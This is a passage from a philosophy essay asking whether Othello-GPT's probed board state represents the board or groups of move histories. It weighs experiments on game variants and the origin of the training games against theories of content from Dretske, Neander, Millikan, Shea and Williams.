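The researchers trained transformers the size of Othello-GPT on one type of game or a mixture of two, with 20 million games of each type. All the networks predicted legal moves almost perfectly, and linear probes could decode the boards. In the mixed networks, the researchers compared the probe vectors for Classic with those for each variant, where a similarity of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. The similarity was about 0.95 between Classic and NoMidFlip in the early and late layers, and about 0.67 between Classic and DelFlank. Editing a variant's board with the Classic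 vectors changed the network's predictions nearly as accurately as editing it with the variant's own vectors.

The shared code for "C3 is mine" in the NoMidFlip result is weaker evidence that the network represents the board than it seems. Most histories leave the same disc on a given square under both sets of rules, so a network that represented groups of histories would also have similar states for the two games. The differences appear where we would expect them on this explanation: at the last layer, the probability that the two games disagree about a square accounts for 95% of the variation in how much the square's vectors differ.

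DelFlank is more informative, because it changes both which histories put a disc on a square and which moves that disc makes legal. The simplest feature shared by the Classic and DelFlank states for C3 is that the player to move has a disc there. The histories that put it there are very mixed, and a defender of proximal content who says that the state represents "a history that leaves my disc on C3 under the rules in force" has to mention the disc to pick them out. This is the best experimental support so far for the board as the content, although it comes from one network architecture, with each model trained only once.

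The Iago results are less dramatic than they look. The Classic and Iago vectors had a similarity of about 0.03, no better than chance. After the researchers rotated one set to fit the other, the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random vectors. When they gave the network Classic games and applied a single rotation to its activations at any one of the first seven layers, it predicted the corresponding Iago moves almost perfectly. The researchers conclude that the network learns an abstract structure that doesn't depend on the tokens. But changing the tokens preserves the relations among histories too, so groups of histories in the two games would also match after a suitable rotation.

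The mixtures also bring back the doubt that a single game removes. Many histories are legal under both Classic and NoMidFlip but lead to different boards, so in the mixed data *H*(*B* | *S*) is greater than zero. The best prediction for the next move *x* combines the two games:

*P*(*x* | *s*) = *P*(*g*₁ | *s*) *u*₁(*x*) + *P*(*g*₂ | *s*) *u*₂(*x*)

Here *P*(*g*₁ | *s*) is the probability that the history *s* comes from the first game, and *u*₁(*x*) is 1 divided by the number of legal moves in that game if *x* is legal there, and 0 otherwise. The second term is defined the same way for the second game. In belief-state terms, the network should now divide its probability between two boards.

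The researchers found that the network keeps information about both boards, though as the game goes on, its representation of the NoMidFlip board becomes less accurate on the squares where the two boards differ. A small group of components in the fourth and fifth layers largely determines which game's rules the predictions follow. The neurons in the fourth layer write a signal only on the squares where the boards differ, and one attention head in the fifth layer passes it on.

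Editing this pathway changed which game the network followed. Among moves legal in only one of the two games, the Classic ones received 48% of the probability without an edit. Edits in opposite directions changed this share to 68% and 1%, while the same kind of edit to another attention head in the fifth layer had no effect.

With DelFlank, by contrast, the network settles on one set of rules early and mostly stops representing the other board. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, only about 19 should still be legal Classic games at the tenth move, so there is little to gain from representing both boards. On longer histories that fit both games, probes at the fifth layer read the Classic board with about 99% accuracy and the DelFlank board with only 67%. An edit at the second layer that pushed the network towards DelFlank raised accuracy on the DelFlank board to 77%.

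These mixtures provide the kind of case that Othello alone lacks. Suppose that a game played under the Classic rules has turned C1 black, but its moves are also legal under NoMidFlip, and the network encodes C1 as white on its NoMidFlip board. That state is wrong if it is about the disc in the game being played, but right if it is about the move sequence, because those moves would leave C1 white under NoMidFlip. A defender of the board reading might reply that the network encodes two possible boards and a probability for each, as a person would if they didn't know which rules the players were using. On this view, the state for C1 represents only what the disc would be if the game were NoMidFlip, and the network is wrong only if it gives NoMidFlip too high a probability.

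*MetaOthello* doesn't choose between these descriptions. It counts an internal representation as a world model if it is "sufficient to reconstruct the latent state of the data-generating process", and the network's state could meet that condition whether it was about the board or the move history.

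## Identifying the board that the state would be about

If Othello-GPT's state is about a board, there has to be a board for it to be about. The three candidates are a board that players used, a variable in the program that generated the games, and an abstract position that the rules define. Which ones exist depends on where the training games came from.

### Where the games came from

Li and colleagues took their championship games from two online sources, one with 7,605 games and the other with 132,921. Championship players normally turn discs over by hand on a physical board, so most of these transcripts presumably record what happened to real discs.

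The random games have no such history, since generating them takes a program but no players or discs. Li and colleagues describe them as leaves sampled from the game tree, the branching diagram of all possible games. They sampled 20 million games for training and 3,796,010 for testing. The whole tree is too large to write out, so the practical way to reach a leaf is to start from the opening position and choose legal moves at random until neither side can move.

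The chess networks that Balogh and Jelasity tested learned from a similar mixture. People played the 16 million Lichess games on screens. Another collection contains 8 million games in which Stockfish, a chess program stronger than any human, played White against programs of varying strength.

| Training games | Board that players used | Variable in a program | Abstract position |
|---|---|---|---|
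| Othello championships | usually physical | not needed | yes |
| Random Othello games | none | yes | yes |
| Lichess chess games | on screen | yes, on the site's server | yes |
| Stockfish chess games | none | yes | yes |
| Random chess games | none | yes | yes |

The version of Othello-GPT with the best evidence for a board state therefore learned from games that nobody played on a board.

### The crow at the window

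The first section's thought experiment, in which an unseen listener calls out legal moves and lays out seeds like an Othello board, includes a real board. Kenneth Li told the original version in *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* (The Gradient, 2023) and credits it to his co-author Martin Wattenberg. The listener is a crow outside an open window. Two friends play inside and say only their moves. The crow can hear them but can't see the board.

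During one game the crow nudges a seed to match each new move, then looks over the grid. One of the friends distracts it and rearranges some of the seeds. When the crow looks back, it calls out a move that is legal only in the rearranged position.

The seeds correspond to the board that a probe decodes, and the prank corresponds to an intervention. Li concludes that the crow represents the state of the game, but makes no claim about whether it understands what it hears.

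It is natural to say that the seeds are about the board on the table, and they can be wrong about it. If one of the friends silently turns over a disc, the seeds no longer match that board, though they still show the position that the spoken moves lead to. If the friends carry on from the altered board, they may soon call out a move that is impossible in the position the seeds show.

To match the random games, we would have to replace the two friends with a program that picks legal moves and a loudspeaker that announces them. The crow could hear the same sequences and lay out the same seeds, but there would be no board in the room. Much of the story's force comes from the presence of that board, which has no counterpart in Othello-GPT's best training data.

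### The board inside the program

The program that generated the random games had a board of a kind. In *Semantic engines* (1981), the philosopher John Haugeland divides a game-playing machine into one part that lists the legal moves and another that chooses among them. In chess, choosing is the hard part, since an average position offers 30 to 35 legal moves and few of them are good. A program that plays Othello moves only has to pick one at random, so nearly all its computation goes into listing the legal moves.

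To list them, it has to work out where the discs are. It can store the board and update it, or reconstruct it from the moves each time, but either way the board is in the computer's memory when the program picks a move. (A table of legal moves for every possible history would avoid this, but it would be as unmanageable as the game tree.) With *B* for boards and *m* for moves, the process is

*B*₀ → *m*₁ → *B*₁ → *m*₂ → *B*₂ → *m*₃ → …

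Each board limits the next move, and that move changes the board. The transcript keeps only the moves.

Changing the stored board can change which moves the program makes, even when the transcript stays the same. Suppose someone pauses the program after C5 and changes the stored value for D5 from black to white, as in the earlier example of an edit to Othello-GPT's activations. The transcript is still "C5", but the program now chooses among five legal moves instead of three. The probability of C6 falls from 1/3 to 0, and that of B5 rises from 0 to 1/5. *MetaOthello* includes a cruder version of this change, in which altering the rules in the generating program produced different games.

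Tampering of this kind would also make the program's board differ from the one implied by the moves, which does not happen in legal play. Othello-GPT would still encode D5 as black after C5, because its activations depend only on the moves. That state would be wrong if it is about the program's board, but right if it is about the move history or the position that the rules assign to that history.

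The causal order differs from the frog's, however. A fly causes the pattern on the frog's retina, but the board *B*₂ is the result of the moves in the network's input, C5 and C6, so it caused neither of them. It helps cause the third move, which the network has to predict. The program's boards therefore influenced the network only through the correct answers used in training. This indirect route matters to any theory of content that requires a causal link.

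It is also unclear which stored board the state would be about. Roughly a quarter of the 20 million games open with C5, and the trained network computes the same activations after that opening every time. About five million stored boards fit those activations equally well, and the program overwrote each of them at the next move. The state might be about the board that the program stored while generating the transcript that the network is processing, but no such board exists when Othello-GPT plays out a game from its own predictions, because no generating program is running.

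One could also object that the variable only represents a board. The philosopher Barry Smith argues in *Searle and de Soto* (2008) that when people play chess over the internet, the states of the computers' memories are records and representations of the game, not part of it. A program can store an Othello position as two 64-digit binary numbers, one for each player's discs, and these look no more like a board than Othello-GPT's activations do.

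Haugeland's account of games suggests a reply. He defines a formal game by its tokens, its starting position and the moves allowed in each position. It doesn't matter what the tokens are made of. Marbles or even helicopters could replace the pegs in peg solitaire if the rules stayed the same. By that standard, a variable that determines which moves can follow counts as a board, just as a wooden one does.

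### A position with no location

Chess players can play without a board by calling out their moves and keeping track of the position in their heads. They can still be right or wrong about where the white bishop is, even though there is no physical bishop. This suggests that a position is an abstract object, an assignment of a state to every square together with the player to move. Such an object has no location and can't cause anything.

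An abstract position exists for every set of training games, and also for the edited board with D5 white, which no legal game could have produced on a table or in the generating program. Vafa and colleagues model Othello with an automaton whose states are positions in this sense.

Two games share their abstract positions if they are formally equivalent in Haugeland's sense. Every position in one game must have a unique counterpart in the other, the starting positions must correspond, and a move between two positions must be possible in one game whenever it is possible between their counterparts. Haugeland's example is peg solitaire and essentially the same game played without a board, using 33 dominoes and two baskets. Each domino is labeled with the letter and number of one hole. A peg jumping from D2 over D3 into the empty hole D4 corresponds to moving dominoes D2, D3 and D4, each to the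 opposite basket.

The mirrored and rotated Othello boards that fit the same transcripts are also formally equivalent, so if the state is about an abstract position, the choice between them doesn't matter.

Smith thinks that a game without a board is less abstract than a number, because it happens at a particular time between particular players. He calls it a "quasi-abstract pattern", which has a history but no physical parts, causes or effects. John Searle, whose theory Smith is criticising, replies in the same volume that this is needlessly paradoxical. He holds that representations of the pieces take the place of the pieces, and that players who keep a written record can always work out the position from it. *Institutions as dispositions* is an attempt to accommodate both views by treating institutions as powers or dispositions. On that account, a position in a game might be little more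 than a set of permissions about what may follow.

The dispute matters for Othello-GPT because its input is the kind of record Searle describes. If nothing exists beyond the record and the rules for reading it, the abstract position gives the state little to be about beyond the model's input. If Smith is right, the position is something more, but it can't have caused the state. The state might still be about the position, since people think about numbers, which don't cause anything either. But something other than causation would have to connect the two.

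### Does a token report a move or make one?

Some records of moves make the moves instead of reporting them, although the transcript has so far looked like a report on a game that took place elsewhere. In correspondence chess, which people play by post, a player makes a move by writing "e2e4" on a card and sending it. If she then puts the pawn on e3 on her board at home, she has set up her board wrongly, and the game continues with the pawn on e4. At a tournament, the written record reports a move made on the board, so if a player moves the pawn to e3 and writes down "e2e4", the record needs correcting.

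Searle's idea of a constitutive rule explains how writing on a card can be a chess move. Smith and Searle (2003) debate the idea in *The Construction of Social Reality* and quote Searle's early statement of it. Table manners regulate eating, which people would do anyway, but the rules of chess create the activity they govern: "Chess has no existence apart from these rules." Constitutive rules have the form "X counts as Y in context C". In correspondence chess, sending the card counts as moving the pawn.

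Smith rejects this treatment of messages. He imagines a giant chessboard on which assistants move the pieces as the players' messages direct. The messages cause the moves and so are not part of the game. Players who use no board exchange the same messages, so Smith concludes that their messages are not part of the game either. But the same act can count as different things in different contexts. As Smith notes when explaining Searle's formula, moving an arm can halt an infantry troop in war or knock over a king in chess. Likewise, a message that is an instruction when there is a giant board can be a move when there is no board.

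The tokens in the championship transcripts are reports, because people would correct the token if it didn't match the move. If a player put a disc on C5 and someone recorded C4, the transcript is wrong. In the random games, the program picks a square, adds its token to the transcript and updates the stored board. Picking the token is therefore the same as making the move, unless a faulty program writes down a different square from the one it picked. The contests that Balogh and Jelasity staged are clearer examples of tokens that are moves, because the network's output was its move against the opponent.

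Searle holds that whether one thing counts as another depends on the attitudes of the participants, and a random generator has none. Smith likewise defines an ordinary game of chess as a series of deliberate moves by players who know the rules. On either view, the random transcripts are games of Othello only derivatively, because researchers wrote the program and treat its output as moves. Haugeland, by contrast, requires only a device that manipulates tokens according to the rules.

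### How far the board is from the input

If the tokens are moves, Othello-GPT receives parts of the game itself, whereas a frog's retina receives only light reflected from the fly. Under the rules, those moves would constitute the board state, much as a couple's vows constitute their marriage, so the network would not have to detect a remote object through its effects. Calling such content distal may suggest more distance than there is.

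But a position differs from any list of moves. In Othello, the lists "C5, C6, D6" and "D6, C6, C5" lead to the same position. A position doesn't need a list of moves, because a newspaper can print a chess problem that doesn't come from a game.

Under Haugeland's definition, a game whose positions are lists of squares and whose moves each add a square to the list is not formally equivalent to Othello, because several lists correspond to the same board. (Haugeland admits that his definition is slightly stricter than necessary.) If we count all equivalent lists as a single position, the game becomes formally equivalent to Othello, as long as play is legal.

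If the state is about an abstract position, the choice between the board and the group of equivalent histories is therefore less stark than it first seemed. In legal play, the two are versions of one formal game, like the pegs and the dominoes. The equivalence fails only for unreachable boards, which differ from one another but all correspond to the same empty group of histories.

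## Applying theories of content to the board state

A theory of content explains why an internal state is about one thing rather than another. Philosophers developed most of these theories for animals, which have senses and a history of natural selection. Othello-GPT has rough counterparts to both in its input and in the training that shaped how it processes that input. We can therefore ask what each theory implies about its board state.

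### Carrying information

In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), the philosopher Fred Dretske starts from the sense in which smoke carries information about fire. A signal *r* carries the information that *p* if, given suitable background conditions,

*P*(*p* | *r*) = 1

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) point out in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that probes test for something close to this. If a classifier can predict what is on a square from the activations alone, the activations carry information about that square.

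Othello-GPT's activations may fall slightly short of the strict standard. The best linear probes were right about 99.6% of squares. If their errors were independent, they would get all 64 squares right in only about 77% of positions, although some of the errors may come from the probes and not the network. Dretske needed to allow for error, so he tied a state's content to the information it carries by the end of a learning period, after which the state can be false. This doesn't help much with Othello-GPT, because training reduces errors gradually and never eliminates them. Looser versions of the theory only require the state to make *p* more probable, and the network's board state easily does that.

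The program's current board did not cause the network's input, but a state can carry information about something that didn't cause it. Goldstein and Levinstein borrow an example from Dennis Stampe, in which a drop in air pressure changes a barometer's reading and also brings on a storm. The barometer carries information about the storm, although neither the reading nor the storm causes the other. Othello-GPT's state is related to the program's board in much the same way, since both result from the same moves.

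A barometer carries at least as much information about air pressure as about a storm, and one could reasonably hold that it represents only the pressure. Similarly, Othello-GPT's activations carry exactly as much information about the set of move histories that lead to a given board as about the board itself. Information alone therefore allows the board to be the content but gives no reason to prefer it to the set of histories.

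### Several routes to one state

Dretske's essay *Misrepresentation* (1986) proposes a way for an internal state to be about an object rather than the input. Suppose that an animal can detect a poison by its colour or by its smell, and that both put the animal in the same internal state. The state doesn't carry the information that the colour is present, or that the smell is, because either could have produced it. But both come from the poison, so the state can be about the poison.

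A critic could still say that the state represents "this colour or this smell", which is a fact about the animal's input. Dretske replies that an animal capable of learning has no fixed list of signs. It may learn to recognise the poison by a sound or a place, which adds to the inputs that trigger the state. Only the state's connection with the poison stays the same.

Transpositions, such as the move orders (C5, C6, D6) and (D6, C6, C5), look like routes of this kind. Othello-GPT's high compression score suggests that it treats them alike. If both orders produce the same internal state, that state cannot carry the information that C5 came first.

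Counting the histories that lead to a board gives odd results in some cases, though. Only one history leads to the board after the opening move C5. If a state could be about the board only when several histories led to that board, the network's state would be about its input after one move and about the board after three. Considering each square separately helps, since many histories leave a white disc on D5.

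More seriously, Dretske's reply to the critic fails here because the set of histories that lead to a given board never changes. The rules of Othello determine which histories belong to *f*⁻¹(*b*), and the network's parameters stay fixed after training, so it learns no new signs of the board. It can process histories that were absent from its training data, but those histories already belonged to the set.

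A second type of input would make the network more like the animal. In *What if Othello-Playing Language Models Could See?*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues trained a model on both move histories and images of the board. They report that the images improved its performance and made its internal representations more robust. If an image and a move history put such a model into the same state, the board would be the obvious thing they have in common. But a model trained on images too can't be used to test what transcripts alone can provide.

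### Constancy

Schulte's solution to the distality problem, in *Perceiving the World Outside*, relies on perceptual constancy. A friend who walks away from you makes an ever smaller image on your retina but doesn't seem to shrink. If *s* is the friend's height and *d* the distance, the angle at your eye is roughly

*θ* ≈ *s* / *d*

The visual system uses other cues to estimate the distance *d* and can then recover the height *s* as *θd*. The result tracks the friend's height rather than the size of the image. Schulte proposes, roughly, that perceptual states have distal content because the systems that produce them have the function of compensating for such variation in sensory input.

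Othello-GPT has to combine the latest move with information about earlier ones, much as the visual system combines the angle with the distance. The token for C6 doesn't by itself determine what happens to the disc on D5. In the example game the move turns that disc white, but in other games the same move leaves it unchanged. The network's encoded discs usually flip when the rules require it.

But producing the same state from different inputs isn't enough for constancy, since a vending machine also reaches the same state whichever coin comes first. Constancy mechanisms correct for the perceiver's relation to an object, such as distance or lighting, which can change while the object stays the same. In Othello, the moves produce the board, so different move orders aren't different views of an unchanged board. Othello-GPT therefore meets Schulte's condition only if constancy includes any computation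 that recovers a stable result from varying inputs.

Schulte's proposal also refers to what a system has the function of doing. To apply it to a trained network, we need to know what functions training can create.

### What training selected for

Teleosemantic theories explain a state's content by its function, which they usually explain by natural selection. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training can play the same role as natural selection, because it retains parameters that reduce the network's errors. Mutations are random, while training adjusts parameters in the direction that lowers the error. Goldstein and Levinstein don't think this difference matters, since both processes create a distinction between working properly and working badly.

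Karen Neander argues in *A Mark of the Mental* (2017) that perceptual content depends on what a system has the function of responding to. A toad's visual state represents small, dark, moving objects because responding to them helped toads catch prey. Her answer to the distality problem is that the toad responds to patterns on its retina as a means of responding to objects in front of it, and not the other way round.

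On Neander's theory, the board is the content only if Othello-GPT responds to moves as a means of responding to the board. But a system can respond only to what causes its response, and the generating program's current board caused nothing in the network's input. The theory therefore counts against that board as the content. It fits the championship games better, because they were played on a board and then recorded. However, the evidence for a board state is weaker in the version of Othello-GPT trained on those games.

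Ruth Millikan, in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), looks instead at the parts of a system that use the state. The content is the condition that must hold for those parts to do their job in the way that selection favoured. A frog's tongue movement feeds the frog only if there is food in front of it, so the state that triggers the movement represents food. In Othello-GPT, later layers use the encoded board to predict the next token. After the move C5, encoding D5 as "yours" makes them give C6 a high probability. That helped in training because the program that generated the games had an opposing disc stored at D5 and could therefore choose C6, so Millikan's theory supports treating the board as the content.

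In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Nicholas Shea asks which relation between a system's states and the world explains its success at a task. For Shea, a task is an outcome that some process has stabilised. According to Williams, Shea accepts three such processes: natural selection, contribution to a system's survival, and learning from feedback. Othello-GPT's training is an example of learning from feedback.

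Shea also requires the relation to explain success directly, without relying on a further relation. This appears to favour the board over the group of equivalent histories. Tracking the group helps the network only because every history in it leads to the same board, and the board determines the legal moves. Later layers work out the legal moves from the states of separate squares, and we need the squares to explain how. This counts against extending the argument to say that the legal moves are the content because tracking the board helps only by determining them.

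The frog and the network differ in how the input is connected to success:

| | What produces the state | What leads to success |
|---|---|---|
| Frog | fly → retinal pattern → state | fly → food |
| Othello-GPT in training | moves → state | moves → stored board → correct next token |

A retinal pattern doesn't feed a frog, so it has no part in the second chain. In Othello-GPT's training, the earlier moves did help determine the correct next token, though by way of the board. The moves are therefore a more serious proximal rival to the board state than the retinal pattern is in the frog's case.

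### Whether the board explains success in training

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask how the vectors inside a network trained on text could be about anything beyond text. They call the connection between a representation and the thing it represents referential grounding. For this, the journal version (2026) requires a state to have a suitable causal or informational relation to the thing and a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying that information. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind, but considers the problem unsolved.

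Most of Coelho Mollo and Millière's case concerns later stages of training, in which people rate a language model's answers. Othello-GPT had no such stage, so applying their case to it depends on their more controversial argument that learning to predict the next token can be enough. They argue that because there are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, a network needs fewer parameters to track the hidden variables that shaped its training sequences than to memorise the sequences one by one. Training therefore favours internal states that track those variables. They offer Othello-GPT as an example, arguing that its board state arose because it helped the network predict legal moves, and so acquired the function of carrying information about the board.

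In Othello, a network that assigns the same state to all 210 openings in the test by Vafa and colleagues doesn't need separate predictions for each. But treating the openings as one group of histories would be just as efficient, so efficiency explains why training would merge them without showing that the merged state is about a board.

The causal structure of the program that generates the transcripts gives a better argument. As the example of tampering with the stored disc on D5 showed, earlier moves affect the next token only through the board the program has stored. If a state's function depends on what caused the successes that training rewarded, this is a reason to think the state represents the board rather than the earlier moves.

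One can object that nobody tampered with the program. A second generator could have no board, only a table listing the legal moves for each move history. If it happened to produce the same 20 million games in the same order, training on them would produce a network with exactly the same parameters. The causal argument implies that the first network's state would be about a board and the second's would not, even though the networks were identical.

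Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this sort of consequence. They imagine a language model whose randomly initialized parameters happen to match those of a trained model exactly. They hold that its states represent nothing, because the model has no history that could give them a function. Someone who thinks that what a network represents depends only on how it works now will find this implausible, and will reject the best teleosemantic argument that the model represents the board.

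A 2026 conference paper, *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, uses teleosemantics to argue against the idea that training on text produces representations of the world. It concludes that the features of a pretrained language model represent co-occurrence statistics, meaning which words tend to appear together, and that fine-tuning then shifts what the features represent towards human beliefs. Othello-GPT was only pretrained, so if the conclusion extends to it, its board state represents patterns in the moves.

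The training method gives this challenge some support, because it only compares the network's prediction with the actual next token. If a bug in the program had occasionally let an illegal move through, training would have rewarded the network for predicting it. Williams makes a similar point about text, that if the most likely continuation of a sentence is false, this kind of training doesn't penalize the falsehood.

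But the relevant statistics are hard to specify in Othello. Most long histories never occurred in training, so the network can't rely on how often particular moves followed them. To give every legal move the same probability after a new history, it needs some general way to work out which moves are legal. If its state represented only the probabilities for the next move, we wouldn't expect it to distinguish boards that allow the same next moves, yet the networks tested by Vafa and colleagues did so to a considerable extent. The challenge could also include statistics about all later moves, but it would then be a version of the view that the state represents which continuations the history allows.

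The dispute depends on whether a state's function must concern what training evaluates. In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) argues that teleosemantic theories require language models to have functions directed at particular things in the world, and to represent those things in ways that help fulfil the functions. On a strict reading, Othello-GPT fails this requirement because its whole task is directed at tokens. But natural selection also favours a frog's states only through their effects on survival and reproduction, and nobody concludes that the frog's visual state is about reproduction.

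Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call a related mistake the "redescription fallacy". Someone commits it by inferring that a model only predicts tokens from the fact that its training minimised errors in predicting them. A part of a system can have a more specific function than the whole system, so Othello-GPT's task could be to predict tokens while the function of its board state is to track discs.

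Teleosemantics therefore supports counting the board state as distal content only if the network learned from games in which a board influenced the next move, and if the causes of success determine functions. Coelho Mollo and Millière write in a later blog post that they hold this part of their view "more tentatively", and that it is most plausible in formally constrained domains such as board games.

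### Structural correspondence

A map represents a city partly because distances on paper mirror distances between streets. Structural theories apply the same idea to internal states. Mirroring alone is not enough, because almost any complex system mirrors something if one can choose which parts correspond. Williams therefore requires the system to exploit the correspondence, and divides this requirement into causal sensitivity and success relevance.

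Causal sensitivity means that later processing depends on the relations among the internal states. In an example Williams takes from Shea, neurons differ slightly in colour. Their shades might happen to mirror something in the environment, but nothing in the brain depends on how one neuron's shade compares with another's, so the shades represent nothing. Williams also notes that editing a single activation shows only that the activation affects later processing, so the experimenter still has to show that relations between activations do too.

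The Othello experiments largely meet this condition. When Nanda and colleagues added a vector for one square, the predicted moves changed in ways that depended on the encoded states of other squares in the same lines. Many neurons in the middle layers also respond to patterns of squares that make a particular move legal. Later processing therefore depends on which square states occur together along a line, as captures do on the board.

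The evidence doesn't cover every correspondence that researchers have found. One probe assigned similar lists of numbers to neighbouring squares, partly reproducing the layout of the board. Nobody has shown that later layers depend on this similarity, so it may play no role in the model's processing.

Success relevance requires the system's success to depend on how closely its internal structure matches the thing represented. Williams imagines that activity in a frog's brain happens to mirror distances among asteroids in a distant galaxy. Even if the frog's behaviour depended on that activity, the asteroids would not help explain how the frog catches flies.

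The actual board matters to how well the network predicts. If an experimenter edits the network's representation of D5 after the move C5, the network's state matches the actual board less closely, and its predictions for the actual game get worse.

However, the same edit makes the state match the actual group of equivalent histories less closely. Williams warns that a system may correspond to one structure only because it corresponds to another, and that this other correspondence may be the only one that explains the system's success. To compare the effects of the two correspondences, we would have to change one without changing the other, which is impossible in ordinary Othello because the board and the group correspond perfectly. The board therefore meets the second condition only if we have some other reason to prefer it, such as its causal role in producing the training games.

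### Mistakes when the input is accurate

A representation has to be capable of being wrong. A frog can mistake a scrap of paper for a fly because its visual input is similar in both cases. A legal transcript, however, fully determines the board, so Othello-GPT can get the board wrong only by making a mistake in its own computation.

This might happen with the early-layer rule for A4. When White's move to A4 captures only along the diagonal, the rule still shifts the encoding of the black discs on B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours", which means white because Black moves next. If other parts of the network failed to correct this, the network would encode a white disc on B4 when the disc there was black.

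People can misrepresent things through computational mistakes alone. A shopper who adds up a bill wrongly has a false belief about the total, even if every price on it was correct. A chess player without a board can hear each move correctly and still be wrong about the position because they forgot where a bishop went.

But the neuron does exactly what its parameters make it do, so we can call the network's result a mistake only if we have a standard for what it should have computed. Millière and Buckner say this standard has to come from a theory of function, because probes and interventions can show what causes an output but not whether the state was correct. The possibility of error therefore depends on the claims teleosemantic theories make about training.

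Once a theory of content has supplied the standard for correct representation, one way to test whether a wrong output results from a misrepresentation is to check whether the probe finds the corresponding error in the activations, then correct the activations and see whether the output becomes right. In Othello, if a misrepresentation caused an illegal prediction, the predicted move should be legal on the mistaken board that the probe decodes, and the model should stop predicting it when the activations are edited to represent the correct board.

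Balogh and Jelasity's chess experiments bear on the first step. If a network makes an illegal move because its board state is mistaken, the move should be legal on the board that a probe decodes. This was true of only 14% of the illegal moves that a probe-targeting opponent provoked from one network. The probe read only the last layer, so this figure doesn't show how often an error in an earlier layer was responsible.

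Even a clear computational error would not show whether the state represents the board or the history. In the A4 example, the state is wrong whether it means that B4 holds a white disc (the distal reading) or that the history is one that leaves a white disc on B4 (the proximal reading). Misleading input would distinguish the two readings, because the state could then be right about the history and wrong about the board.

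In championship transcripts, the recorded moves can differ from the moves played. If someone recorded C4 when the player had put a disc on C5, a network that processed the transcript perfectly would represent a board that matched the recorded moves but not the discs on the table. This is a mistake only if the content is the physical board used in that game, rather than the abstract position that the recorded moves determine.

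### Philosophers' verdicts on Othello-GPT

Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that models trained on games such as Othello represent the game environment, including board states. They consider whether a probe might extract only the moves and work out the board itself, but they reject this based on experiments that edit the model's internal state. Those edits would also work if the internal state represented a group of equivalent move histories rather than the board.

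They are more cautious about calling the result a world model. They note that the rules of Othello resemble a grammar that allows some sequences and forbids others, so learning them may not show that a network can model physical processes. They also accept that structure alone does not always determine what a state represents, since different things can have the same structure.

Millière and Buckner reach a similar verdict using the idea of exploited correspondence. They define a world model, in a minimal sense, as a representation that preserves the structure of a system's environment and affects its behaviour. Othello-GPT seems to them to be a paradigm case. They leave open whether it meets two further standards that a more demanding definition might set. The first is having one coherent model of the game, which they doubt Othello-GPT has, given the evidence of local rules. The second is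 using its board representation for planning, and they know of no evidence that the network tries out sequences of future moves to find a way to win.

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz divide understanding into three levels. As Goldstein and Levinstein summarise them, a model at the first level has features that correspond to concepts, at the second it tracks facts that connect those features, and at the third it finds compact circuits that make memorising the facts unnecessary. Tracking which disc is on which square fits best at the second level. The many local rules inside Othello-GPT count against placing this tracking at the third.

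These verdicts mainly reject the idea that Othello-GPT has only memorised moves or learned superficial patterns. The evidence supports them on that point. To conclude that the content is also distal, they need a reason to prefer the board to the group of histories that determines it, and the theories differ on whether there is one:

| Theory | Condition for content | Verdict on the board | What the verdict rests on |
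|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske (1981) | The state carries information about it | Possible, but no better than the group of histories | Both receive exactly the same information |
| Dretske (1986) | Several kinds of input lead to the same state | Weak support | Transpositions provide routes, but the rules fix the full list |
| Schulte | The system compensates for variation in its input | Undecided | Whether recovering the board from different histories counts as constancy |
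| Neander | The system has the function of responding to it | Against the generating program's board | That board did not cause the network's input |
| Millikan | It must obtain for the state's users to succeed as they did under selection | In favour | The program's board determined which tokens could come next |
| Shea | Its relation to the state directly explains success at a stabilised task | In favour, with some doubt | Whether the board explains success more directly than the histories do |
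| Coelho Mollo and Millière | The state carries information about it and was selected for doing so | In favour, tentatively | Whether rewarding correct tokens can select for tracking the board |
| Williams | Processing depends on the corresponding structure, and success depends on the match | First condition largely met, second undecided | The board and the group of histories correspond perfectly |

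## Carrying the verdict over to models trained on natural language

Even if Othello-GPT's state is about the board, a model trained on sentences may have no states about the things those sentences describe, because text relates to the world differently than a transcript relates to a board. Some of the differences make it harder for a model to acquire a state about the world, but others would make such a state easier to recognise.

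### How text differs from a transcript

| | Random Othello games | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| What the input settles | the whole board | a small part of the state of the world |
| How tokens relate to facts | picking a token makes the move | most sentences report facts that hold anyway |
| Who produces it | a program that follows the rules | people who choose their topics, make mistakes and write fiction |
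| Coverage | every legal move has the same chance | far more on some subjects than on others |

An Othello transcript fully determines the board, but a piece of text *S* does not fully determine the state of the world *W*, so *H*(*W* | *S*) > 0. Someone may write "The keys are in the drawer" when the keys are there or when they have fallen behind the desk, and a model that processes the sentence computes the same activations either way. If its state is about the keys, it is right in the first case and wrong in the second, but if it is about the sentence, it is right in both. A language model can therefore process its input without error and still be wrong about the world. The frog is in the same situation when somebody drags black paper past it, but this situation never arises in legal Othello.

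The same gap limits what a model can recover. If *X* stands for its activations, then

*I*(*X*; *W*) ≤ *I*(*S*; *W*) = *H*(*W*) − *H*(*W* | *S*) < *H*(*W*)

A probe for an Othello board can in principle reach 100% accuracy, but a probe for facts about the world often can't. Since nobody knows the highest accuracy that second probe could reach, a low score might mean either that the model is poor or that the text didn't settle the facts.

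Most sentences also report things that exist apart from them, although some, such as promises and laws that move a capital, bring about what they state. Writing that Warsaw is the capital of Poland doesn't make it the capital. This independence makes it easier to say what a language model's state would be about. Warsaw also helps to cause sentences about it, through the people who write them. The generating program's current board, by contrast, caused none of the moves in the network's input, which counted against it on Neander's theory.

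The causal link is loose, though. Williams points out that people constantly write about things that are absent, past, merely possible or fictional, so a word is poor evidence that the thing it names is nearby. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) presents a well-known thought experiment about models that have only text. Two English speakers on separate islands exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually answers one of the islanders in place of the other. Bender and Koller think the octopus cannot represent a coconut, however fitting its replies are.

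The octopus has less information than the crow outside the window, which heard enough to lay out the whole board. The islanders' messages leave most of their islands undescribed, so the octopus couldn't map the islands even if it used every signal perfectly.

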